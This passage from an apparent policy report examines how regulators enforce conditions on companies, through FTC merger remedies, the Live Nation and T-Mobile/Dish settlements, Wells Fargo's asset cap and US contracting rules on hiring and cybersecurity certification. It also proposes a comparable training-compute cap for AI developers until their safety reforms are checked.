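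Once the deal closes, the agency can no longer delay it but can still sue to undo it. By then, though, the companies have combined their staff and computer systems and closed duplicate offices, and a court will hesitate to separate them. OpenAI's restructuring, which two state attorneys general allowed on conditions in 2025, would be similarly hard to reverse.

A smaller loss L in the compliance test makes cheating much more tempting. Suppose the merged company would save $0.3bn by breaking its commitments. A 7.5% chance of detection and punishment would be enough to deter it if it stood to lose the whole $4bn merger, but the chance would have to be 60% if the worst it faced was a $0.5bn penalty.

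An agency can avoid much of this problem by making the companies carry out the condition before it approves the merger. For example, it can require an *upfront buyer*, meaning that the companies cannot merge until they find an acceptable buyer for the factory or brand they are giving up. The FTC began requiring this more often after a 1999 study of its orders from the early 1990s. It also shortened the deadline for sales made after a merger to six months and appointed independent monitors more often.

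### How often merger remedies work

The FTC's next study, *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017), covers all 89 of its merger orders from those years. They affected about 400 markets and included 79 divestitures (required sales) to 121 buyers. According to the FTC, its staff used three methods:

| Orders | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 50 case studies in many industries | Interviews with nearly 200 businesses, and seven years of sales data from significant competitors |
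| 15 orders on supermarkets, drug stores, funeral homes, dialysis clinics and other health care facilities | Questionnaires to the buyers |
| 24 orders on pharmaceuticals | The FTC's own files and public information |

In the case studies, staff counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two to three years, and as a qualified success if recovery took longer. More than 80% of the orders were successes or qualified successes. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's summary, *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* (2017), points out that close to 20% therefore failed.

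Every required sale of an ongoing business succeeded, but sales of selected assets, such as a product line without the organisation around it, succeeded only about 70% of the time. An ongoing business comes with its own staff, customers, suppliers and accounting systems, while the buyer of selected assets has to supply whatever is missing. The FTC found that some buyers needed more time than expected to take over back-office functions, which increasingly include complex computer systems. It also found that a buyer's success depended partly on adequate funding. Buyers of selected assets tended to do well when they already ran a similar operation and knew the customers.

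A successful sale needs little monitoring because the new owner competes to make money, whether or not anyone is watching. The agency still has to check that the sale goes through and that the seller helps with the transition, which usually takes months.

Even in that short period, though, problems can go undetected. Both FTC studies found that buyers were often slow to report problems to the agency or the monitor, even though they were losing money. This may be because a buyer that still depends on the seller for billing or supplies does not want to antagonise it. The companies that applied for AT&T's patents had no such relationship to protect.

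The FTC was evaluating its own remedies, and its ratings depend partly on the opinions of people in each industry about how competitive it was. The gap in results between sales of whole businesses and sales of selected assets may also be partly due to differences between the deals. Companies are more likely to offer selected assets where no separate business exists to sell, and these could be the markets where competition is hardest to restore anyway.

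The economist John Kwoka's *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015) had reached a less favourable conclusion. It pools published studies of price changes after particular mergers, and finds that prices often rose even where an agency had imposed a remedy. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, replied that the sample was too small and unrepresentative to support general conclusions about policy, and Kwoka published a defence. Prices are a better measure than interviews of whether customers suffered. But economists can only study mergers with good price data, and they tend to choose controversial ones, so Kwoka's sample probably makes remedies look worse than they usually are. The FTC's finding about whole businesses is more useful because it compares remedies that the same staff judged by the same standard.

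### Live Nation's promise not to retaliate

Live Nation was the largest concert promoter in the United States, and Ticketmaster was the largest ticket seller. The Justice Department worried that the merged company could force venues to buy its ticketing by withholding Live Nation's tours from those that switched to another seller.

The 2010 consent decree included some structural remedies, requiring Ticketmaster to sell one ticketing business and license its software to a rival promoter, AEG. But the merged company kept both its concerts and its main ticketing business, so it still had an incentive to favour Ticketmaster's customers. The decree therefore barred the company for ten years from retaliating against venues that used another ticketing company.

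A breach of this rule is difficult to prove because it depends on motive, whereas anyone can see whether a company has sold a factory. A tour can skip an arena because the dates don't fit, the hall is too small, the rent is too high or the arena has left Ticketmaster, and only the last reason violates the decree. An investigator needs internal messages, or a venue manager willing to testify against a company that supplies many of the venue's concerts.

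In December 2019, months before the decree was due to expire, the Justice Department said that Live Nation had repeatedly broken it by threatening to withhold concerts from venues. The company agreed to extend the decree by five and a half years and to accept an independent monitor and a penalty of $1m for each violation. The monitor raised d, the chance of detection, but if an exclusive contract with a large arena earns the company more than $1m, the penalty cannot deter a violation even when the monitor catches every one.

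Live Nation also risked another lawsuit, and in 2024 the Justice Department and a coalition of states sued, seeking to separate it from Ticketmaster. The trial began in March 2026. One week in, the department settled. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, lists the terms:

- Live Nation keeps Ticketmaster, and the decree against retaliation runs for another eight years.
- It sells 13 concert venues and ends a ticketing agreement with the venue company Oak View Group.
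- New exclusive ticketing contracts can last no more than four years.
- At amphitheatres that Live Nation owns, Ticketmaster's service fees cannot exceed 15%, and outside promoters can sell up to half of their tickets through rival platforms.
- A $280m fund pays the states' monetary claims.

More than 30 states refused to join and continued the trial. On 15 April the jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had monopolised large amphitheatres and forced artists who wanted to play there to use its promotion services. The jury also found that fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket, which the law triples to $5.16. According to Newsday, the overcharge finding covers 22 states and could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

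The verdict does not prove that the 2010 decree caused the harm or that blocking the merger would have prevented all of it. Ticketmaster dominated ticketing before 2010, and the findings about artists concern a practice other than retaliation against venues. The 2019 accusations are more direct evidence of the decree's weakness because they concern that retaliation, which the decree prohibited.

The Justice Department's main argument for the settlement is speed. According to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*, it claims that artists and venues will benefit much earlier than under any remedy the states could win. The claim has some merit, since the trial over remedies is due to start in February 2027 and appeals could last into 2028. Shorter contracts are also easy to verify, because anyone with a copy can read the end date. But the settlement's central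 term extends a promise that the department had accused Live Nation of breaking, and the company keeps the combination of businesses that makes breaking it profitable. The National Independent Venue Association objects that the deal leaves Live Nation's core leverage intact.

The Tunney Act requires a federal judge to decide whether the settlement serves the public interest. In October, Live Nation disclosed White House contacts that it had not previously reported, including a call between President Trump and its chief executive in the month before the settlement. The state attorneys general want the judge to examine those talks and reject or change the deal. The judge had not ruled by late November, Houghton reports. Live Nation expects the states to end up with much the same terms as the federal government, according to Axios' *Live Nation and Ticketmaster lose antitrust case* (2026).

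### The plan to replace Sprint with Dish

In 2018 T-Mobile agreed to buy Sprint for about $26bn. They were the third and fourth largest of the four national mobile carriers, and they charged less than the other two. The Department of Justice's complaint, *United States et al. v. Deutsche Telekom AG et al* (2019), describes a price war between their prepaid brands in 2017. Sprint's Boost Mobile offered four lines for $100, T-Mobile's Metro responded with three for $90, and Boost then offered five for $100. The department estimated that without such competition, Americans would pay billions of dollars more each year.

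The Justice Department filed the complaint and a settlement on the same day. T-Mobile and Sprint could merge if they helped Dish, a satellite television company, become the new fourth carrier. Dish already held a large amount of *spectrum*, the licensed radio frequencies that mobile networks use, but had no mobile network or mobile customers. Under the settlement, Dish would gain customers and use T-Mobile's network for up to seven years while it built its own.

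| What the 2020 judgment arranged | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dish buys Boost and Sprint's other prepaid brands, with more than 9 million customers | Boost still operates, but relies on other carriers' networks |
| Dish can buy Sprint's 800 MHz spectrum after three years | Dish obtained more time, then did not buy it |
| T-Mobile offers Dish at least 20,000 cell sites and 400 shops that it no longer needs | Dish has abandoned its own network |
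| Dish builds and runs a national network | The court ended this duty in July 2026 |
| Dish's customers can use T-Mobile's network | Still in force until April 2027 |

T-Mobile's duties were specific, and many carried financial penalties. It had to forecast which cell sites it would shut down, and it owed $50,000 for each error above a 2% allowance, rising to $100,000 if its forecasts stayed poor. It had to provide services, such as billing, at cost, and for two years it could not rehire employees who had moved to Dish. A court-appointed trustee monitored compliance. The settlement addressed many of the problems the FTC had found in its study of earlier sales.

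Dish had obligations too. If it declined to buy the 800 MHz spectrum, it would owe the government $360m unless it had built a core network and was offering 5G service to at least 20% of the population within three years. It also promised the FCC that it would cover 70% of the population by June 2023, and reported meeting that deadline. All the parties had told the Department of Justice that they would not later plead hardship to change the terms. But in 2023 Dish asked the court for more time to buy the spectrum, and the department supported an extension in *United States' Response to Defendant Dish Network Corp.'s Motion for Relief* (2023).

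Coverage is easy to measure, but it was a poor proxy for what the government wanted, because a network that reaches 70% of the population puts no pressure on rivals' prices if few people use it. Dish's parent company, EchoStar, had heavy debts. Its bankruptcy filings show that Dish's wireless business spent more than $13bn on the network between 2020 and 2025, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026).

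In May 2025 the FCC opened an inquiry into whether EchoStar had built what it promised and was using its spectrum. Within months EchoStar agreed to sell much of that spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX. Broadband Breakfast's *America Loses Dish, a National Wireless Carrier, in 2025* (2025) puts the sales at $42.6bn and reports that EchoStar was dismantling the network. In June 2026 Dish's wireless business filed for bankruptcy.

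By then the Justice Department had asked the court to release EchoStar from its duty to run a network, and nobody objected. Judge Timothy Kelly agreed in July. The department said there was "no available outcome" in which EchoStar could remain a network operator (Fierce Network, *EchoStar off hook for operating own mobile network*). Seven years earlier, the department had expected Dish to become an "independent and vigorous competitor".

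Dish argues in court that the FCC forced it to sell the spectrum, and that it could not keep paying for towers as a result. American Tower, one of the companies suing it for unpaid rent, says the sale was voluntary, according to Wireless Estimator's *Judge ends EchoStar's obligation to build its own mobile network* (2026). Both could be partly right. The inquiry threatened EchoStar's most valuable assets, but the buyers were also offering about three times what the network had cost to build. The FCC's pressure to use the spectrum probably hastened the end of a competitor that another agency had set out to create.

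### Why relying on Dish was risky

The department had said in its complaint that entering the market was so difficult that no other company was likely to replace Sprint's influence in time. Yet the settlement depended on Dish doing so with assistance. Dish had to raise the money, finish the network, attract customers from much larger rivals and keep its spectrum. If each of these steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be only 41%.

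T-Mobile had no reason to want Dish to succeed, because Dish's failure would leave it with one fewer competitor. Fines for handing over cell sites late would not change that incentive, since T-Mobile could hand over every site on schedule, pass every check by the trustee and still benefit if Dish failed. A firm can meet every duty in a settlement without the settlement achieving its purpose.

A stronger condition would have penalized T-Mobile if no fourth carrier emerged. Agencies sometimes use a "crown jewel" clause, which obliges a company to sell more valuable assets if it cannot complete the sale it promised. The department could have tried to extend this idea, for instance by requiring T-Mobile to give up more spectrum or offer cheaper network access if Dish's customer numbers fell below a target. T-Mobile would have objected to being penalized for Dish's mistakes, and Dish might have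 competed less hard if its failures brought it more help. Blocking the merger would have avoided both problems, although Sprint might have weakened as an independent company.

A fourth national network may still appear. In October 2026 SpaceX said that its Starlink satellite business would become a major mobile carrier (CBS News, *SpaceX says Starlink is set to become a "major mobile carrier"*). SpaceX has also discussed buying Boost, but de Looper (2026), in *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*, notes that Boost leases its capacity from AT&T and T-Mobile and that analysts doubt SpaceX would inherit the agreements. If SpaceX becomes a serious competitor, it will do so more than six years after Sprint disappeared and by a route not planned in the 2020 judgment.

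The government regained some leverage over EchoStar when the company needed permission to transfer its licences. In May 2026 the FCC approved the sales on condition that EchoStar put $2.4bn into a trust fund for the companies that had built its network and were still owed money. EchoStar's bankruptcy filings then suggested that an $8.8bn loan between its own subsidiaries might count as a claim on the fund, which would have used up all of it. The FCC had kept the power to amend the fund's rules, and on 30 July, two days after EchoStar paid in the money, it excluded the loan.

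## Wells Fargo: growth capped until reforms were checked

Live Nation and T-Mobile completed their mergers first and had to keep their promises afterwards. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reversed this order with Wells Fargo, then the country's third-largest bank. In February 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing until the bank had reformed how it managed risk, and it kept the limit in place for more than seven years.

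### How the cap worked

To meet sales targets, employees at Wells Fargo's branches opened accounts that customers never asked for. In September 2016 two federal agencies and the Los Angeles city attorney fined the bank $185m after finding roughly 1.5 million such accounts from 2011 to 2015, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth*. Abuses in its car-loan and mortgage businesses then came to light.

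The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) said these scandals had a common cause: the bank had put growth first without an effective system for managing all its main risks, so serious problems did not reach the board of directors. Four directors were to leave within the year. The bank could keep taking deposits and making loans, but could not grow beyond its existing size.

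The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) set out the terms:

1. The bank's total assets, averaged over two quarters, could not exceed their level on 31 December 2017, which was about $1.95tn. A bank's assets are mainly its loans, securities and cash.
2. Within 60 days, the bank had to submit a plan to strengthen the board's oversight of managers and another to improve its management of compliance and operational risk.
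3. Once the Fed had accepted the plans, the bank had to adopt and implement them.
4. An outside expert acceptable to the Fed had to review the improvements.
5. The cap would end when the Fed confirmed in writing that the bank had met all these conditions.

A second outside review would later assess whether the improvements worked and would last, but the cap did not depend on it.

The 2018 order let Fed officials decide whether to lift the cap. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the Fed's governors to vote on it, and in May 2018 the chair, Jerome Powell, agreed, according to her office's *After Push from Senator Warren, Federal Reserve Will Require Public Board Vote* (2018). The governors removed the cap on 30 May 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order*). They relied on the outside review and the Fed's own assessment of the bank, according to the announcement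 four days later (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the order ended in March 2026, after the bank completed the second review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### Why the bank agreed

Some of the bank's senior executives flew to Washington to argue against the cap, but the bank then signed the order and gave up its right to a hearing. It probably expected the cap to cost it little. It forecast that the cap would cut its 2018 profit by $300m to $400m, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018), and its chief executive, Tim Sloan, said the bank might satisfy the Fed by that September. Over the next few months, more stock analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them.

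*Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt, 2025) estimates that the cap had cost the bank about $36bn in profits by early 2025. That is 90 times the top of the bank's forecast for the first year. In the acceptance test, the cost of an open-ended condition depends on how long the firm expects it to last, so Wells Fargo might well have fought a $36bn fine even though it accepted the cap.

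### A penalty that grew by itself

Published estimates of the cap's cost rise steeply over time. *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (InvestmentNews, 2020) reports a Bloomberg calculation that the bank lost about $4bn in profits over the first two and a half years, assuming it would otherwise have matched its competitors' growth and profitability. Refinitiv (2023) calculated that by January 2023 the bank had $650bn less in assets than if it had kept pace with the six largest US banks, which had grown by a third in five years. Wells Fargo usually earns about 1% a year on its assets, so the gap was costing it roughly $6.5bn a year. Levitt's later figure combines major rivals' growth with Wells Fargo's own profit margins.

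A simple calculation shows why the cost accelerated. Growth of a third in five years is about 6% a year. If Wells Fargo had grown at that rate, then after t years it would have had extra assets of

$1.95tn × (1.06ᵗ − 1)

The table assumes that it would have earned 1% a year on them.

| Years under the cap | Missing assets | Profit lost that year | Total lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.12tn | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |
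| 3 | $0.37tn | $3.7bn | $7.3bn |
| 5 | $0.66tn | $6.6bn | $19bn |
| 7 | $0.98tn | $9.8bn | $37bn |

A month's delay cost the bank about $0.1bn in the first year and $0.8bn in the seventh, without further action by the Fed. Under the cap, Wells Fargo paid for every delay, including the Fed's own, whereas delay has helped Meta in its dispute with the FTC. Todd Phillips, a former lawyer at another bank regulator, says in American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* that keeping the cap in place used no federal resources.

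All these figures are rough, because nobody knows how fast the bank would have grown without the cap. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo will need a formal vote from the Federal Reserve* (2018) thought that bad publicity might have slowed its growth anyway. The figures also depend heavily on which rivals the bank is compared with, since rivals' assets grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. And the cap did not always bind. More than five years in, the chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said that weak loan demand and deposit trends meant it was not a material limit at the time, though it had been and would be again (Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*). The cost therefore probably came in bursts, especially during the pandemic.

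### Why reform took seven years

Sloan soon moved his forecast from September 2018 to early 2019, and then to some time after 2019. He resigned in March 2019, and two weeks later the bank stopped giving dates. The Fed had rejected the bank's first plan in late 2018 and was still waiting for a new one in August 2020, InvestmentNews reported, so the bank had not got past the second step two and a half years after signing.

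The work was also much larger than the bank's executives had realised. Levitt describes a manager who looked into a complaint about an out-of-date balance and found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. The bank had no adequate system for ensuring that staff processed deposits quickly, and it had to check thousands of other procedures for similar gaps. Each repair took months. A panel questioned the executive in charge and scored the work out of 100, and a low score meant redoing some of it.

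Some of the delay came from the order itself, because the bank and the Fed needed months to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a plan. Their exchanges were confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether the bank was failing or the Fed was being cautious. Greg Baer, who led a trade group for large banks, said the Fed should either explain where the bank stood or lift the cap.

An earlier restriction had worked much faster than the 2018 order. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed to produce an acceptable plan for winding itself down in a crisis, and the Fed barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up international units. The bank submitted a better plan within months and won approval. Lifting the earlier restriction only required the bank to write a document, whereas the 2018 order required more than 200,000 employees to work differently.

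### Did the cap cause the reforms?

Much of the progress came after Scharf took over in October 2019. He hired thousands of people to oversee risk and said he spent more than half his time on the work. The cap had been in force for 20 months under his predecessors without producing an acceptable plan, which suggests that new management mattered a great deal. But the rising cost of the cap also gave the directors a strong reason to want a chief executive who would put reform first, so the effects of the cap and the new management overlap.

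Other regulators were also pressing the bank. In 2021 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, penalised Wells Fargo for failing to meet a separate 2018 order, as Dodd Frank Update reported. The next year the bank reached a $3.7bn settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. No comparable bank went through the same scandals without a cap, so it is impossible to isolate the cap's effect. The cap was probably the main reason reform stayed at the top of the bank's agenda for years after public anger had faded.

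The pressure was limited, though, because the cap restricted the bank's size but still let it pursue business that earned more from the same assets. In December 2022 the consumer bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, said that new products and other efforts to raise profits had delayed needed reforms.

The quality of the reforms is also hard to judge from outside. In a letter published by her office in November 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) objected to lifting the cap on the basis of an analysis the bank had paid for. Facebook's privacy assessments had the same weakness, but Wells Fargo's reviewer had less power to clear its client. The bank needed the Fed's approval for both the reviewer and the scope of the work, and the Fed made its own assessment before lifting the cap. Still, the Fed's two-page order removing the cap does not describe what the reviewer or the Fed's staff found.

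### How the bank adapted and who bore the cost

Wells Fargo could still change its mix of business under the cap. In early 2018 it pushed out $15bn that financial institutions had deposited, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. Over the next two years it held less cash and expanded its reverse repo business, which makes short-term loans backed by securities (*How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo*). It also sold its asset management division, its student loans and several other businesses, although Scharf said that the cap was not the reason.

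The cap affected households less than companies. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor, and a co-author found that the bank kept deposits from households and small retail customers but gave up larger corporate deposits, many of which went to regional banks. Muccigrosso (2025), in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, reports their estimate that the bank lost 2.2% of aggregate bank deposits because of the cap.

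Small businesses suffered most visibly in the spring of 2020, when the government launched an emergency loan programme through banks. Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10bn of these loans before reaching the cap. On 8 April, the Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* excluded the loans from the cap, on condition that the bank gave up its fees from them. When the first $349bn of national funding ran out days later, the bank had arranged only about $120m, according to Levitt.

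The cap also worried other banks. In October 2024 Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer when an analyst asked whether the bank was under a secret asset cap, and its shares had fallen 5% by the time she denied it. That month the OCC capped the assets of TD Bank's US retail business at $434bn after money-laundering investigations.

### A growth cap for an AI developer

A regulator could similarly cap the compute that a developer uses for training at its current level until an outsider has checked a set of safety reforms. The Fed's order suggests five things such a cap would need.

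| | Wells Fargo | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Total assets, averaged over two quarters | Computing operations used for training over the past 12 months |
| Baseline | The level on 31 December 2017 | The total for the 12 months before the regulator announced the cap |
| Reforms | Plans for board oversight and risk management | Specific safety practices, with the evidence required for each |
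| Reviewer | An outside expert whom the Fed accepts, then the Fed | An assessor whom the regulator picks and the developer pays, then the regulator |
| Release | Written confirmation that the bank has met the conditions | The same, with a deadline for the regulator to answer |

Choosing the quantity to cap is the hardest part. Banks already reported their total assets every quarter on a standard form. Training compute would need a similar report and a reliable way to check it, and the total would have to include work done in rented data centres and by subsidiaries and contractors. If the cap covered only the largest training run, a developer could split its work into several smaller ones. Compute used to serve customers should probably fall outside the cap, much as Wells Fargo could keep serving its customers. But a developer can use a finished model to generate training material for the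 next one, and compute used for that would have to count as training.

The baseline should come from a period that has already ended, so the developer cannot inflate it. The developer's models could still become more capable under a fixed compute cap. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result each year, after three years the developer could train a model that would originally have taken eight times its limit. A compute cap would therefore be more useful for motivating a developer to finish reforms than for protecting against dangerous models.

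A cap on training compute would also set a developer back much faster than the Fed's cap did Wells Fargo. In the calculation above, the bank had about two-thirds of the assets it would otherwise have had after seven years. If rivals doubled their training compute every year, a capped developer that started level with them would have half as much as they did after one year and an eighth after three. A slow review could ruin the company, so the regulator would need a deadline and enough expert staff to meet it. Customers would also move to competitors, as Wells Fargo's corporate depositors did, which would make the public safer only if those competitors were more careful.

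The bank and the Fed spent months on the phrase "adopt and implement", which is a good reason to define each reform precisely at the start. The regulator must also decide whether the developer has to show that its reforms work or only that it has made them. The Fed lifted Wells Fargo's growth cap before ending the rest of its order, so it gave up most of its leverage before the last check. A regulator could instead raise the compute limit each time the developer passes a review, and lift it entirely only after the last one.

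Some AI training, such as work on making models safer, might deserve an exemption. The Fed set a useful precedent in 2020, when it exempted emergency loans from Wells Fargo's growth limit but didn't let the bank keep the fees. A similar rule for AI would be hard to enforce because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more profitable too.

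## US government contracts: hiring rules and security certification

The Federal Reserve could cap Wells Fargo's growth because the law gives it authority over banks. Governments can also influence companies they do not regulate by attaching conditions to their purchases. For nearly 60 years, the United States used its contracts to change whom companies hired, and there is good evidence that this worked for at least part of that time. The Defense Department has had less success using contracts to improve its suppliers' computer security. For years it let suppliers assess their own security, and in July 2026 it suspended a plan to have outsiders check it.

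### What a buyer can demand

A government buyer can write a requirement into a contract without the statute or formal rule that a regulator needs, and a firm that dislikes the requirement can sell to someone else. In 1964 Congress banned job discrimination at all but the smallest private firms. The next year President Lyndon Johnson went further with Executive Order 11246, which required federal contractors to make active efforts to employ minorities. Because he had done this by executive order rather than through a new law, a later president could revoke it the same way, and President Trump did so in January 2025.

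A buyer's leverage depends on how much of the firm's business it provides. Suppose a firm gets a share g of its revenue from the government. On those sales it earns a margin m above what it could make by using the same staff and equipment for other customers. If a condition applies to the whole company and costs a fraction c of its total revenue, the acceptance test becomes

c ≤ m × g

If government work earns a 10% profit margin, a company that gets 60% of its revenue from the government will accept a condition costing up to 6% of its total revenue, while one that gets 5% will refuse anything above 0.5%.

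The government's share of a company's sales matters much less when the condition covers only work done under the contract, because the cost of complying then rises with the size of the contract. A company with few government sales, such as an AI developer with a large commercial business, may therefore build a product to the government's specification but refuse to change how it serves its other customers.

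The government may end up paying for the condition it imposes, because if all bidders face the same extra cost, they can all add it to their prices. A fixed cost, such as a new security system, is harder on small suppliers because it takes a larger share of their revenue, and they cannot add all of it to their prices without losing to bigger competitors.

### Hiring rules for contractors

Under Johnson's order, as the government later applied it, a company with at least 50 employees and a federal contract worth $50,000 or more had to write an affirmative action plan for every workplace, even those that did no government work. In the plan, the company compared the number of minority workers in each type of job with the number of qualified minority workers available locally. Where there was a gap, it had to set goals and a timetable for closing it, and make a "good faith" effort to meet them.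 Such companies employed about a quarter of the US workforce, according to *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017).

Companies that lagged behind could lose a lucrative contract, as the American Economic Association (2017) notes, but this rarely happened. Even in 2004, a busy year, the Labor Department reviewed only about 1% of the workplaces covered. It usually settled violations by agreement, and that year it collected $34.5m for more than 9,000 workers. More than 500,000 companies held federal contracts between 1972 and 2001, yet the government had barred only 43 from federal business by the end of that period. About half had refused to write a plan or hand over personnel data. Such refusals are much easier to prove than a lack of good faith. The government reinstated about 60% of the barred companies, typically after nine or ten months.

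At that rate, a workplace would be inspected about once a century. Under the compliance test, we would expect few companies to have made much effort.

Miller checked what they actually did, using the reports that larger companies must file each year on the race and sex of their staff. His data run from 1978 to 2004. His main sample has 36,030 workplaces whose parent companies became contractors and later stopped, and he compares them with 161,703 workplaces that were never covered. He estimates

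Black share of employees = workplace effect + region-and-year effect + controls for size + θⱼ

The workplace effect removes lasting differences between employers, and the region-and-year effect removes changes that affected all employers in a region. θⱼ is the remaining change in the Black share j years after the company's first contract, relative to the year before that contract. θⱼ was flat before the first contract and began to rise as soon as the company became a contractor. If contractors had been companies that were already hiring more Black workers, θⱼ would have been rising before the first contract.

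After five years, the Black share of employees had risen by about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 13.5%. At a typical workplace in the sample, with 170 employees, that is between one and two more Black employees. The pattern was similar for Hispanic employees, but the order had little effect on women's employment.

The Black share rose by another 0.8 percentage points in the five years after a company stopped being a contractor. Miller finds little evidence that hopes of winning another contract explain this increase. Former contractors were about as likely to get a future contract as companies that had never had one, and the gains lasted just as well at former contractors that never won another.

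Miller argues instead that the order led employers to invest in better ways of choosing staff, such as job tests, trained personnel specialists and links with schools and employment agencies. Once they had paid for these, it was worth continuing to use them. He cannot rule out other explanations, such as managers changing their minds about Black applicants after hiring more of them. Either way, the saving from breaking the condition (s in the compliance test) shrank over time and may have become negative. If a contract required an AI developer to build a good testing team, the team might outlast the contract. A promise to delay risky products probably would not, because every delay costs the developer again.

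Other researchers have found smaller effects. In 2016 the economist Fidan Ana Kurtulus compared contractors with non-contractors and found an increase of less than 0.1 points that soon disappeared. Miller's figure is much higher, which the Richmond Fed attributes to the choice of comparison group. Many non-contractors used to be contractors, and if their Black share was still growing, including them in the comparison group would hide much of the order's effect. Miller's comparison group is therefore better.

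The more serious challenge comes from *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a Census Bureau working paper that bases its method on Miller's. It uses data from 2000 to 2014 and finds no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Both results could be right, because by 2000 most large employers may have adopted modern hiring methods anyway, or companies may have learned that penalties were unlikely. The order probably had a modest effect in the late twentieth century and little by the time Trump revoked it.

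### How contractors graded their own security

Military suppliers often hold sensitive but unclassified documents, such as technical drawings, which the government calls *controlled unclassified information*. A standard clause in defence contracts requires suppliers to protect this information by following NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls include limiting who can log in, keeping records of activity and encrypting data.

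Suppliers check themselves against the list and report a score to the Defense Department. A perfect score is 110, and each missing control subtracts one, three or five points, so a score can be negative. The score is less precise than it looks, because the supplier decides what counts as meeting each control and may lose business if it reports a low score.

Contractors' CMMC scores reached a record high in 2026, but many contractors were not confident that the scores were accurate, according to *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026). *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, in which contractors' confidence had outgrown their ability to document compliance. Both companies sell security products or services to contractors, so they benefit from such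 findings, but contractors have little reason to invent doubts about their own scores.

The False Claims Act is the main deterrent to lying. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees who know about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In the compliance test, the triple damages raise L, and the reward for informers raises d without requiring government inspectors. According to GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC*, false security attestations can lead to liability under the Act and to criminal penalties.

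Actual recoveries are small, though. Cybersecurity settlements under the act totalled $52m in the last fiscal year, according to *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (2026), from the trade newsletter Pacific CMMC Intelligence. About 76,600 companies need to meet all 110 controls, according to *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, an article by the security vendor Infonaligy. If one in ten of them had overstated its score, and all the settlements had come from this group, the average would be about $6,800 per offender.

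Compliance costs far more than that. The federal Small Business Administration estimates that a small firm spends about $388,600 to meet the standard and assess itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Averages understate the threat to a large contractor, since any of its thousands of employees might report it, but a small supplier with a few loyal staff had little to fear.

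### The move to outside certification

The Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in early 2020 to make suppliers prove their security. It finalised the rule in October 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. The programme has three levels.

| Level | What it protects | Controls | Who checks |
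|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 basic controls | The supplier |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | All 110 | Usually a private assessor |
| 3 | The most critical of this information, against skilled and persistent attackers | All 110 and some extra | Government assessors |

The department expected about 95% of Level 2 suppliers to need a private assessor, according to the security vendor Secureframe. SecurityWeek reports that self-assessments for Levels 1 and 2 became part of the programme on 10 November 2025, that new contracts were to start requiring outside certification at Level 2 a year later, and that Level 3 was to follow in November 2027.

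Six months before the 2026 deadline, only 1,042 companies had a Level 2 certificate, 1.4% of those that needed one. In March, Congress's audit office, the GAO, had warned in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that the department relied on private assessors and had no documented plan for a shortage of them.

On 13 July the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, suspended the second phase and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. Its release *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) says that self-assessments and the duty to protect data remain. Government staff will also assess selected suppliers. A companion memo told contracting officers to remove outside certification from both existing and new contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

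The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there were too few assessors to meet the deadline (Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). Yet ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck*, another vendor's page, calculates that assessors could have done 1,496 assessments in one recent month but used 8% of that capacity, because most suppliers were not ready.

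These claims are compatible. Assessors would have needed more than four years to certify everyone even at full capacity, and more than 50 years at the rate they were actually working. The requirement applied only to new contracts at first, so the department did not need every supplier to qualify at once, but it needed many more than 1,042.

The department could not realistically refuse to buy from 98.6% of these suppliers, and the suppliers may have realized this. Each supplier that put off the work made the department less likely to enforce the deadline.

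### Did certification drive out small suppliers?

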